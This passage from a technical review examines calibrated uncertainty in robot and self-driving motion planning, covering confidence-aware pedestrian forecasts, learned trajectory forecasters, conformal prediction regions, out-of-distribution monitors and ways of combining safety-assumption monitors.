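The 2018 paper claims that its trajectories are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". The same team's journal article, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), says more cautiously that this holds "to a good approximation". Even so, the 1 percent refers to the forecast's own probabilities, which may not be calibrated.

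### Recorded walks and simulated flights

To test the planner, Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 16 people walking in three settings each, for a total of 48 walks. In one setting, the person walked straight to a goal on the robot's list. In another, the person walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. In the third, the person walked to two goals on the list and then back to the start, which was not on the list.

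The researchers then simulated drone flights while replaying the recorded walks. They compared a drone that inferred β with drones that kept it fixed at 0.05 (almost no confidence in the model) or at 10 (very high confidence). For each flight they measured the smallest horizontal distance between drone and person, and how long the drone took to reach its destination.

| Setting | Smallest distance | Flight time |
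|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unmodelled spill | Larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |
| Unmodelled goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

Inferring β improved both distance and time with the spill, but only time with the unknown goal. The paper's conclusion nevertheless calls the flights safer in both settings.

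At the spill, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the drone that inferred β. A likely reason is that a very low β describes somebody who wanders at random. Ten steps of 0.2 metres in random directions typically end about 0.6 metres from the start, while ten steps straight ahead end 2 metres away. Although a low β widens the forecast, it therefore gives too little probability to places further along the person's path.

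The experiments support adapting β over keeping it at either extreme. They don't show that adapting β beats a well-chosen constant, because no drone flew with β fixed at, say, 1. They also can't confirm the 1 percent limit. Even if none of 48 independent flights ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 collision-free flights.

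The recorded people also could not react to the drone, which existed only in simulation, so the experiment could not test the planner's assumption that people ignore the robot. Real people may, for example, stop in surprise in the drone's path. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone, a palm-sized Crazyflie 2.0, around a walking person. This showed that the system runs in real time, but one demonstration provides little evidence of how often it fails.

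### Several robots and several people

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert et al., 2018) extends the planner to multiple robots and people. Planning for all the robots together quickly becomes too slow, so the robots plan in a fixed order of priority. The top-ranked robot plans without regard to the other robots and sends them its path and tracking-error bound. Each lower-ranked robot treats the paths of all higher-ranked robots, widened by their bounds, as moving obstacles. This requires a fast and reliable connection between the robots.

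The system makes a separate forecast for each person and combines the collision risks $p_i$ as if people moved independently:

$$P(\text{collision with anybody at moment } \tau) \approx 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

If three people each pose a risk of 0.4 percent, the combined risk is 1.2 percent, so the planner rejects a point that it would have accepted for any one of them alone. For risks this small, the formula gives almost the same result as adding them, and the true risk can't exceed the sum, so assuming independence between people is close to the most cautious choice. To combine risks over time, however, the planner uses the largest risk at any one moment, which is the most optimistic choice.

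The separate forecasts do not account for how people influence each other. Bajcsy and colleagues expect the confidence parameter β to compensate, because two people who walk around each other leave their shortest paths, which lowers the robot's confidence in both forecasts. In a test with two Crazyflie drones and two people, confidence fell and the forecasts widened as the people passed each other, and one drone waited until a person had gone by.

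In a larger simulation, five robots crossed an area of 25 by 20 metres with ten pedestrians, and all reached their goals within 98 seconds. The simulated pedestrians also moved away from the robots, so the safe result was not due to the robots' planning alone. Forecasting took about 0.15 seconds per person, so one processor would need 1.5 seconds to forecast ten people in turn, although the forecasts can run in parallel. Bajcsy and colleagues did not solve the problem of ensuring that a robot with a safe plan can always find another one, and left it for future work.

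### Forecasting with simulated walkers

These systems looked only 2 seconds ahead, partly because they computed a probability for every grid cell a person might reach. On their project page, Fisac and colleagues suggested sampling as a next step, and Lu and colleagues built a forecast of this kind. It uses 8,192 particles, each of which stands for one possible future of the person:

1. Place all particles at the person's current position.
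2. Give each particle a β and a goal, drawn at random from the robot's joint belief.
3. Draw an action for each particle from the noisily rational model with its own β and goal, and move the particle accordingly.
4. Smooth the particles' positions, count how many fall in each grid cell, and store the result as the forecast for that moment.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each further moment.

Each particle keeps its β and goal throughout, so the forecast doesn't wrongly average over β at every step. Before smoothing, the random error is small except for the rarest events. A place with a true probability of 1 percent receives about 82 particles, give or take 9, so the estimate is typically off by 0.1 percentage points.

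The particles don't affect each other, so a graphics processor can move them all at once. With five values of β, ten goals and 96 possible actions, forecasting ten steps for one person took 0.008 seconds. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over a plain Python version of the same particle method on an ordinary processor, which took 2.493 seconds. Compiling the program reduced that to 0.229 seconds without a graphics processor, so the graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 29. The study did not time the older grid method on the same computer.

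The speed is still useful. A person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot driving towards her at 1 m/s come 55 centimetres closer to each other in 0.229 seconds, but only 2 centimetres closer in 0.008 seconds.

Lu and colleagues ran their real-world tests with a wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. A fixed camera tracked people as they walked to randomly chosen goals. The robot did not have access to these goals.

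| | Test with five people | Test with two people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | 21 | 8 |
| Forecasts per second | 11 | 45 |
| New plans per second | 10 | 30 |
| Robot's speed | 0.7 m/s on average | Up to 1.1 m/s |

The planner was more permissive than the drone's, which rejected any point with a collision probability above 1 percent. It added a large penalty to points with a probability of at least 10 percent. In the test with five people, if the planner found no collision-free path in time, the robot continued with its previous one. To combine the forecasts for several people, the planner used the highest probability in each grid cell. If two people each have a 6 percent chance of being in a cell, this method gives 6 percent, but if they move independently, the chance that at least one of them is there is 11.6 percent.

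At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore made fast movements almost impossible in the forecast for anyone standing still. This gave the robot more room, but the forecast will miss a standing person who suddenly starts moving quickly.

The tests did not measure whether the forecasts were calibrated, and Lu and colleagues give no collision counts or distances. They do report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's behaviour. They suggest adding a tracking-error bound like FaSTrack's. They also observed that people often adjusted their movements to the robot, which may explain some of the safe encounters.

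The particles could also solve the problem of adding up risk along a path. The planner would only have to count each particle that the robot would hit at some point along the path, and count it once. In the aisle with ten shelves, about 66 different particles would stop at each shelf, for a total of 655 out of 8,192, which is the correct 8 percent. But Lu and colleagues convert the particles into a separate grid for each moment, which discards the information about which particles belong to which walk.

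### Updating a safety guarantee on the road

A reachability-based forecast is the set of places that another road user could reach through sufficiently likely actions. The set changes whenever confidence changes, and recomputing it from scratch usually takes too long. A car could store precomputed sets for a few confidence levels, but Nakamura and Bansal argue that these tend to be too cautious because many details of the situation become known only on the road.

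They instead trained a neural network in advance to output the reachable set for any starting speed and any range of steering and acceleration within its training limits. On the road, the car queries the network with the range of actions that its β-adjusted forecast allows. Checking for a collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

The tests used two recorded scenes in which Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts traffic, predicted badly. In both, the simulated car approached an intersection at 21 m/s. In the scene with the U-turn, the 2 seconds of extra warning let the car using β detect the danger 52 metres before the stop line instead of 10, and it could stop by braking at 4.2 m/s². Without β, the car needed 22 metres to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², and it hit the other car. In the scene where a driver ran a stop sign, the car detected the danger 48 metres before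 the line with β and 6 metres without it, and again only the car using β avoided a crash.

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes chosen because the forecast fails there, so the results can show that it helps in such cases, but not how often it would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. They also set the minimum β, 0.03, by hand to work well in these same scenes. The guarantee is limited because, for each control, such as steering rate, the method keeps only the middle 7.5 percent of the predicted distribution. At the minimum β the distribution is 5.8 times as wide, so this range covers about 41 percent of the original distribution. A wider range would quickly make the car too cautious, because the calculation allows the driver to hold the most extreme action in the range for all 3 seconds. The network also only approximates the true reachable set.

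Engineers can also update confidence in a whole system's safety argument while the system runs. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the argument still holds. Confidence in a claim rises while there are no violations and drops promptly when one occurs. They demonstrated the method in a simulation of a driving function for construction zones, with a learned detector for traffic cones. They chose a fast reaction over an exact Bayesian update, which suits an alarm, but engineers would have to check the confidence values against outcomes before a planner could use them as probabilities.

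## Confidence in learned trajectory forecasts

A neural forecaster learns from recordings how road users move, so engineers don't have to specify how people choose their steps. For each person, it typically outputs several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread around it. As with detection scores, the training loss determines what these probabilities refer to.

### Crossing or waiting

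If a woman at the kerb may either cross or wait, a forecaster that outputs only one path will tend towards the average of the two, an unlikely path that leaves her standing in the road. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates intent uncertainty from control uncertainty. Intent uncertainty is about what a road user will do, such as cross or wait, and control uncertainty is about how they will do it, such as how fast they will walk.

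Their network gives each of $K$ paths a probability $\pi_k$. For each time step $t$ along path $k$, it also outputs a mean position $\mu_t^k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t^k$, which describes the spread. The density of a future path $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$, given the observations $x$, is a Gaussian mixture:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\bigl(s_t;\ \mu_t^k(x),\ \Sigma_t^k(x)\bigr)$$

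Suppose the woman has a 0.7 probability of crossing. In two seconds, the crossing path puts her 2.8 metres into the road, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, while the waiting path keeps her at the kerb. The probability that she will then be more than 2 metres into the road is 0.7 × 0.945, or 0.66. Repeating this calculation for every place and time gives an occupancy forecast.

The product over $t$ treats the errors at different moments as independent once the path is known, but a woman who walks faster than predicted is ahead of the forecast at every moment. The mixture can therefore give accurate probabilities for her position at each moment but inaccurate ones for her path as a whole.

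For a recorded path $s$, the training loss is

$$\ell = -\log \pi_{\hat k}(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(s_t;\ \mu_t^{\hat k}(x),\ \Sigma_t^{\hat k}(x)\bigr)$$

where $\hat k$ is the path closest to what the person really did. The first term raises the probability of that path. The second moves it towards the recorded positions and fits its spread. Researchers call this winner-take-all training, because the other paths don't move. Training on the full mixture formula instead often makes all the paths nearly identical.

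Chai and colleagues fixed $K$ coarse paths in advance and let the network learn only the deviations from them. Many later forecasters learn the paths themselves with the same kind of loss.

### Why an accurate path can have a poor probability

The first term of the loss is lowest when $\pi_k$ equals the frequency with which path $k$ is closest, so a path's probability depends on which other paths are on the list.

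Suppose 70 percent of people at this kerb cross and 30 percent wait. Those who wait all end up in the same place, so one path with probability 0.3 is enough for them. Those who cross differ in speed and direction, so the network spreads them over ten paths, each with a probability of about 0.07. These probabilities are correct for the event that the loss refers to. But if the system keeps only the five most probable paths to save computing time, one waiting path and four crossing paths remain. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 raises the probability of waiting to 0.52, so the planner treats a person who will probably cross as slightly more likely to wait than to cross.

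In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the similarity between winner-take-all training and K-means, a clustering method that assigns each data point entirely to the nearest centre. They tested three forecasters that output 64 paths and kept only five for evaluation. The table shows how far the best of the five ended from the true endpoint on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

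| Forecaster | Five most probable paths | 64 paths merged into five | Trained to output only five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-e2e | 5.37 m | 2.85 m | 2.94 m |
| EMP | 4.86 m | 2.53 m | 2.45 m |
| Wayformer | 8.29 m | 3.05 m | 2.98 m |

Merging combines paths with nearby endpoints into groups and averages each group, weighted by probability. It uses the same 64 paths as the first column, so the large errors in that column come from the probabilities and not from a lack of good paths. But an average of several paths may be close to many futures without matching any of them. On the larger Waymo dataset, merging halved Wayformer's error, but the share of cases in which all five paths missed by too much rose from 70 to 76 percent.

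Wu and colleagues also retrained only the probabilities. They shared the credit among the predicted paths in proportion to how well each explained the recorded path, instead of giving it all to the closest one. This reduced Wayformer's error from 8.29 to 5.70 metres on nuScenes, but only from 10.99 to 10.37 metres on Waymo. *ModeSeq* (2024) changes the training itself. Its network outputs paths in sequence, and the loss is lower when a path that matches the recorded one comes early. On one benchmark, a path matches if it ends within 2 metres of the recorded endpoint.

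### Measures that ignore the probabilities

The errors in the table are minimum final displacement errors (minFDE), the distance between the true endpoint and the closest predicted endpoint. It does not take into account the probabilities or the other paths. A forecaster can score well with one accurate path and four that cut across the car's lane, although a planner might brake for those four.

The Argoverse benchmarks, of which *Argoverse 2* (2023) is the newer, also use a version that takes the probability into account. As *Foresight in Motion* (2025) states it, if $p$ is the probability of the best path,

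$$\text{brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1-p)^2.$$

Suppose the best paths of two forecasters both end 1.0 metre from the true endpoint, but one forecaster assigned its path a probability of 0.9 and the other assigned 0.1. Both have a minFDE of 1.0, but their Brier-minFDE scores are 1.01 and 1.81 respectively.

The added term can also be used to check the probabilities in the study by Wu and colleagues. Subtracting minFDE from the Brier version leaves the average of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the best path. For the five most probable paths on nuScenes, this average is about 0.65 for all three forecasters. Giving each of the five paths a probability of 0.2 would score 0.64, so the probabilities did no better than equal ones. When the selection also skipped near-duplicate paths, retraining the probabilities improved the choice of paths but left the average at about 0.65,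 so it did not raise the probability of the best path.

The Brier version also has weaknesses. Its penalty can't exceed 1, so a path that is 0.8 metres more accurate makes up for the entire difference between a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.1. It also rewards overconfidence when there are more than two paths. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 that the woman crosses, 0.3 that she waits, and 0.1 that she steps out and turns back. A forecaster that states these values has an expected penalty of 0.324, but one that states 0.67, 0.33 and 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.300. This gives developers who tune for the measure an incentive to drop unlikely paths, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. The full Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all the paths, is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probabilities.

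### Are the probabilities and spreads calibrated?

Displacement error doesn't measure whether paths with a probability of 0.7 come true 70 percent of the time. To test that, researchers must first define when a path has come true. They could count the path on the list that is closest to the true one, or any path that ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint, and the choice affects the result much as the IoU limit does for detectors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* reports that researchers have paid far less attention to calibration than to other aspects of uncertainty in forecasting. Underestimating uncertainty is more dangerous for a planner than overestimating it, and the survey concludes that current systems often underestimate it in novel or complex scenes and overestimate it in familiar ones.

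*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses both Argoverse datasets and measures ECE. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the path probabilities, with one parameter $\alpha_k$ per path. The expected probability of path $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means more certainty. Parameters of 7 for crossing and 3 for waiting give crossing an expected probability of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Parameters of 70 and 30 give the same expected probability with a standard deviation of 0.05. A planner could treat the first forecast more cautiously, if the network does output low parameters in unfamiliar situations.

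Small datasets and new locations make calibration harder. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) present SHIFT, a forecaster that chooses among a set of candidate paths and uses traffic rules as prior knowledge, which can compensate for missing examples. They trained it on reduced amounts of nuScenes data and also tested it in a location not used for training. They report substantially better calibration than earlier methods.

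Forecasters that draw random sample paths from a learned distribution, such as diffusion models, have no built-in probability for each path. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) adds a second network that ranks the samples by their estimated error. The ranking is useful for choosing which paths to keep, but it doesn't provide probabilities that a planner could compare with a 1 percent risk limit.

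The predicted spread around each path should be tested separately. For a circular Gaussian in two dimensions, a circle with a radius of 2.15 standard deviations should contain the true position 90 percent of the time. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the radius is 1.07 metres. If the real standard deviation is 1 metre, that circle contains the person only 44 percent of the time. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), a study of pedestrian forecasts on the ETH and ZARA recordings, notes that predicted regions can shrink almost to points and miss the true position. It adds a training requirement that the regions be reliable.

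*DD-MDN* (2026) relies on the negative log-likelihood to calibrate the spread at each time step. In theory this loss is lowest for the true distribution, but a low loss in training does not ensure good spreads on new data. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Wayformer's average negative log-likelihood for its five most probable paths on nuScenes fell from 4,404 to 1,796 when they retrained the probabilities. Even 1,796 is so high that some true positions probably lay many standard deviations from all five paths. Retraining the probabilities can't correct that, because it leaves the spreads unchanged.

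### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

A forecaster may predict a plausible path with a narrow spread even in a scene unlike any in its training data. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, estimate epistemic uncertainty separately for the road user's past behaviour, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. If a car meets an unusual roundabout, uncertainty about the road layout should rise while uncertainty about the driver's behaviour stays low. Engineers can then see what kind of training data is missing. Unlike an ensemble, the method needs only one pass through the network.

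Another approach is to monitor forecast errors as they become known. A fixed limit on the error produces many false alarms because large errors also occur in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that errors on three driving datasets fall into a low-error and a high-error group. The high-error group made up 5.9 to 42.3 percent of the errors, depending on the dataset and forecaster. A monitor therefore needs to account for which group is normal in the current situation.

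A monitor can also accumulate evidence over several errors before raising an alarm. In a simple version, it adds up the amounts by which successive errors exceed 1 metre, subtracts the amounts by which they fall short, and never lets the total go below 0. If errors rise from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and the alarm limit is 2, the alarm comes at the fourth large error, while a single error of 2 metres does not trigger it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) uses a more general statistic that doesn't require engineers to know what the errors will look like after a change. The paper proves limits on the false-alarm rate and the delay, based on a statistical model of how errors vary in familiar traffic. On three driving datasets, its method also detected changes sooner than earlier methods did.

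Monitoring forecast errors involves a delay, since the error of a three-second forecast is known only after three seconds. Errors of half-second forecasts are available sooner but may look normal until a driver starts an unusual turn. Uncertainty estimated from the scene itself is available at once, but it may be too low when people behave unexpectedly in a familiar-looking scene. A system could combine error monitoring with scene-based uncertainty.

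### Regions that contain the whole path

Instead of relying on the network's own spread, engineers can use conformal prediction to set the size of a region from errors on held-out examples. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, draw a circle around each predicted position. The car or robot stays out of all the circles, so it is safe if the pedestrian stays inside them. For a permitted error rate $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the radii $C_t$ should satisfy

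$$P\bigl(\|Y_t - \hat Y_t\| \leq C_t \ \text{ for all } t = 1, \dots, T\bigr) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where $Y_t$ is the true position and $\hat Y_t$ the predicted one. Each recorded walk counts as one calibration example, for the same reason as a sequence of frames showing one traffic sign.

Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $T$ steps. With $\delta = 5$ percent and $T = 20$, each circle may fail 0.25 percent of the time. With $n$ calibration walks, the radius for a step is the prediction error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta/T) \rceil$ from the smallest. With fewer than 399 walks, this rank is higher than $n$, so the radius is infinite.

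Dividing the error in this way is valid but cautious, because it counts each failure separately, even though someone who walks faster than predicted will probably leave several circles in a row. In a simulation with three pedestrians and 2,000 calibration walks, the circles contained 498 of 500 test paths, or 99.6 percent, although the target was 95 percent. The circles were therefore larger than necessary, which leaves the robot less room.

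Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the division by giving each walk a single score, its largest weighted error:

$$R = \max\bigl(\alpha_1 \|Y_1 - \hat Y_1\|,\ \dots,\ \alpha_T \|Y_T - \hat Y_T\|\bigr)$$

Conformal prediction sets one limit $C$ for this score, and the radius at step $t$ is $C/\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight for that step. Without the weights, the large errors at the end of the path would determine the radius at every step. The method chooses the weights on one part of the calibration data to make $C$ as small as possible, and calibrates $C$ on the rest.

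| For 20 steps and a permitted error of 5 percent | Error divided among steps | One score per walk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of calibration walks | 399 | 19, plus some for the weights |
| Simulated paths fully covered, average of 100 trials | 99.45% | 95.58% |

The single score also gave much smaller regions. It is the better choice when a planner needs the whole path at once, although with only 19 walks, one unusual walk would determine every radius.

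Both methods place circles around one predicted path, which is inefficient for the woman at the kerb. If she is predicted to cross but waits, she may be 2.8 metres from her predicted position after two seconds. A circle large enough for both possibilities also includes places where she will almost certainly not be. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* also objects that a correction after training doesn't improve the forecast's own uncertainty regions.

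A region guarantees safety only if the planner can always find a path outside it, which Lindemann and colleagues assume in their proof. They also ran a more realistic test in which a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. For this test, they let the planner violate its distance limit if necessary and used the smallest radius found at any time for each forecast length. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs, within the target of 5, but the proof doesn't strictly apply to this test because of these two changes.

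### When the robot changes how people walk

Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements do not change how people walk. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. But a pedestrian may cross in front of a slow car and wait for one that accelerates, so recordings of the first situation are not exchangeable with recordings of the second.

Calibration becomes circular when people react to the robot. Suppose engineers calibrate on recordings of a cautious robot and find that 95 percent of people stay within 0.5 metres of their predicted paths. With this small radius, the planner lets the robot pass people closely. Some people now stop or jump aside, and fewer than 95 percent stay within the radius. Recalibrating on the new recordings gives a larger radius, which makes the robot more cautious, and people change their behaviour again. *Who Moved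 My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the system's own controller causes it.

One response is to adjust the regions during operation. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the permitted error rate after every observation:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

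Here $\delta$ is the target rate, $\gamma$ is a learning rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest position was outside its region and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, a miss lowers the permitted rate from 0.05 to 0.031, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises it by 0.001, so 19 successes cancel one miss. The permitted rate therefore stays within its range only if about 1 in 20 regions misses, whatever causes the errors.

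This argument doesn't need exchangeability, but the guarantee is weaker. It covers only forecasts one step ahead, which is 0.05 seconds for the study's simulated drone, since it replans 20 times a second. For longer forecasts, the method uses the errors of earlier forecasts as an estimate, without a guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time. An average of 95 percent over ten seconds allows ten misses in a row, so the regions may fail for half a second just as the robot passes a person.

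Dixit and colleagues tested the drone against a thrown frisbee in 1,000 simulations for each target rate. At a target of 5 percent, the drone avoided the frisbee whenever the planner found a solution, but the planner found one in only 80.9 percent of the runs, compared with 90.3 and 97.6 percent for two other methods. They attribute the lower rate to sudden changes in the size of the regions. The test also does not address the original objection, because a frisbee does not react to a drone.

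Another response is to add a margin for how much people might change their behaviour when the car's plan changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres. The car carries out the same plan many times, and its engineers measure how far pedestrians deviate from the forecast. Before they change the plan, they calculate an upper limit on how far the change could shift a pedestrian's path. If the measured radius is 1.1 metres and the shift is at most 0.3 metres, a radius of 1.4 metres is safe for the new plan.

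Under its assumptions, this method keeps the collision risk within the chosen limit for every new plan, including the first time the car uses it. However, it needs a lot of data. For a risk limit of 5 percent and a 5 percent chance that the calibration data are misleading, the formula requires at least 600 runs of each plan. The car also follows a fixed sequence of controls in each run, without reacting to the pedestrian.

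The most doubtful assumption is that a small change in the car's movement causes only a small, known change in the pedestrian's. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may start walking because the car is slightly slower. Two seconds later she is almost three metres from where she would have been if she had waited, so the margin would have to be very large. The researchers tested the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, in tests where they could choose how the surroundings reacted.

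Other methods calibrate for the plan the robot will carry out. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and calibrating forecasts of people's movements given that path. Its tests are all in simulation, and the calibration carries over to a real crowd only if real people react to a robot as the simulated ones do. *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a margin at which the robot's behaviour and people's reactions no longer change each other. Its safety target applies only once the system reaches that stable state.

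*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as causes of such shifts besides the robot. It uses a robust form of conformal prediction that allows for a difference between the calibration data and the conditions in which the system is used. Engineers still have to decide how large a difference to allow for.

### Errors from the detector and tracker

*RealTraj* (2024) points out that most pedestrian forecasters are trained and evaluated on tracks in which every past position is correct, whereas a real car must also handle missed detections, false detections and tracking errors. A forecaster that is well calibrated on a benchmark may therefore be overconfident in a car.

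Tracking errors are common. *HiMAP* (2026) notes that most reported IDF1 scores, which measure how consistently trackers keep identities apart, are below 72 percent. If two people pass each other in opposite directions and the tracker swaps their identities, each track shows a person who suddenly turned round. The forecaster then predicts that both will walk back the way they came. *HiMAP* reconstructs past paths from the detections instead of relying on tracked identities.

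Small position errors matter too, because the forecaster infers speed from the recorded positions. If two positions recorded a second apart each have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the errors are independent, the estimated speed has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres per second. Over three seconds, this produces a standard deviation of 0.42 metres in the predicted distance travelled. Many trackers calculate such uncertainties, but *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) found that most forecasters use only the most likely position.

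*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) passes on both the error in each position and the uncertainty about which detection belongs to the person. It combines them using the law of total variance, as in an ensemble, by adding the average variance of the possible positions to the variance between them.

Suppose a tracker following a woman gives one detection a probability of 0.8 of being her and another, a metre away, a probability of 0.2. If each detected position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.17, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41 metres. A forecaster that received only the more likely position would start with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, about a quarter of the true value.

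During training, the method adds artificial errors that persist from one frame to the next, as real tracking errors do. If a parked van hides half of a pedestrian, her measured position may be off in the same direction for a second. A forecaster trained with independent errors would learn to remove them by averaging a few frames, which doesn't work when the error persists.

A detector can also pass its class probabilities to the forecaster, and one of the forecasters in the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* uses them. Suppose an object is a pedestrian with probability 0.7 and a cyclist with probability 0.3, and that it will enter the road with probability 0.2 if it is a pedestrian and 0.6 if it is a cyclist. The combined probability that it will enter the road is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. A system that used only the more likely class would forecast 0.2. In Tempe, combining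 forecasts this way would have preserved several possible paths while the labels kept changing. The calculation requires calibrated class probabilities, so an overconfident detector would distort the forecast.

Passing the tracker's uncertainty to the forecaster lets the forecast widen where tracking is poor and stay narrow where it is good. But this can also count the same error twice. A forecaster trained on real tracker output has already learned a spread that includes typical tracking errors, so adding the tracker's variance afterwards makes the forecast too wide. Engineers can avoid this by feeding the variance into the network during training.

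Conformal regions can account for perception errors without a formula for them. Engineers give the forecaster the tracker's output for each calibration walk and compare the forecasts with hand-labelled positions, so tracking errors enlarge the regions' radii. Like margins around bounding boxes, the regions don't cover pedestrians the detector misses.

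## Combining confidences to predict whether a system stays safe

Passing a pedestrian safely depends on the detector locating her accurately, the pedestrian staying inside the forecast region, and the brakes responding as the planner expects. A car may have a separate confidence value for each condition, but the decision to drive on depends on the overall probability that it will stay safe. Ruchkin and colleagues developed a framework called CoCo (confidence composition) that combines the separate values into one.

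### From a safety proof to a set of monitors

The framework has three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, and write down a logical formula over them, such as "$A_1$ and $A_2$", that is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a confidence monitor for each assumption, which estimates from the observations so far the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on held-out data.
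3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a rule that suits the formula.

For the proof, verification software computes all the states the system could reach under its neural-network controller and checks that none is unsafe. The proof depends on assumptions about where the system starts, how it moves and how its sensor readings relate to its true state. If any of these assumptions fails on the road, the proof no longer applies, and repeating it while driving would take too long. In the pedestrian example, $A_1$ could be the assumption that the detector places her within half a metre of her true position, and $A_2$ that she stays inside the forecast region.

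Ruchkin and colleagues look for assumptions under which the proof succeeds by dividing the possible starting states and model parameters into small blocks and verifying each block separately. Narrow assumptions make the proof easier but the monitor less useful. For example, if engineers proved safety only for noise-free sensors, every real reading would violate the assumption and the alarm would sound constantly.

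### Counting only overconfidence

A monitor that underestimates safety causes false alarms, while one that overestimates it can let a car drive into danger. The ECE and the maximum calibration error treat both mistakes alike. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduced the conservative calibration error (CCE), the largest amount by which a monitor's output exceeds the observed frequency. For a monitor $M$ of an assumption $A$,

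$$\text{CCE}(M, A) = \max_{p}\,\bigl[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 in situations where the assumption holds 80 percent of the time, and 0.6 where it holds 90 percent of the time. Its maximum calibration error is 0.3, but its CCE is 0.1, because the larger gap is an underestimate. A CCE of 0 or below means the monitor is never overconfident. A monitor that always outputs 0 also has a CCE of 0 or below, so a low CCE alone doesn't make a monitor useful.

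To lower the CCE, they fit Platt scaling with a loss that weights the two mistakes differently. If $a_j$ is 1 when the assumption held in case $j$ and 0 when it did not, and $m'_j$ is the recalibrated output, the loss is

$$-\sum_j \bigl[(1-\lambda)\, a_j \log m'_j + \lambda\,(1-a_j)\log(1-m'_j)\bigr].$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is ordinary Platt scaling. With $\lambda = 0.8$, cases in which the assumption failed count four times as much as cases in which it held. An output that minimised this loss would have a quarter of the true odds, so a true probability of 0.9 would become 0.69. DETR's weighted loss distorts scores in the same way, but here the distortion is intentional. It makes the monitor more cautious but worsens its ECE.

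### Five rules for combining two monitors

The table shows the rules that Ruchkin and colleagues compared for combining confidences in two assumptions that must both hold, and the result of each rule when the monitors' confidences are 0.9 and 0.8.

| Rule | Combined confidence | Result | Needs joint recordings of both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $M_1 M_2$ | 0.72 | No |
| Weighted average | $w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2$ | 0.85 with equal weights | No |
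| Power product | $(M_1 M_2)^2$ | 0.52 | No |
| Logistic regression | $\sigma(w_0 + w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2)$ | Depends on the fit | Yes |
| Sequential Bayes | Updated at every step | Depends on the data | Yes |

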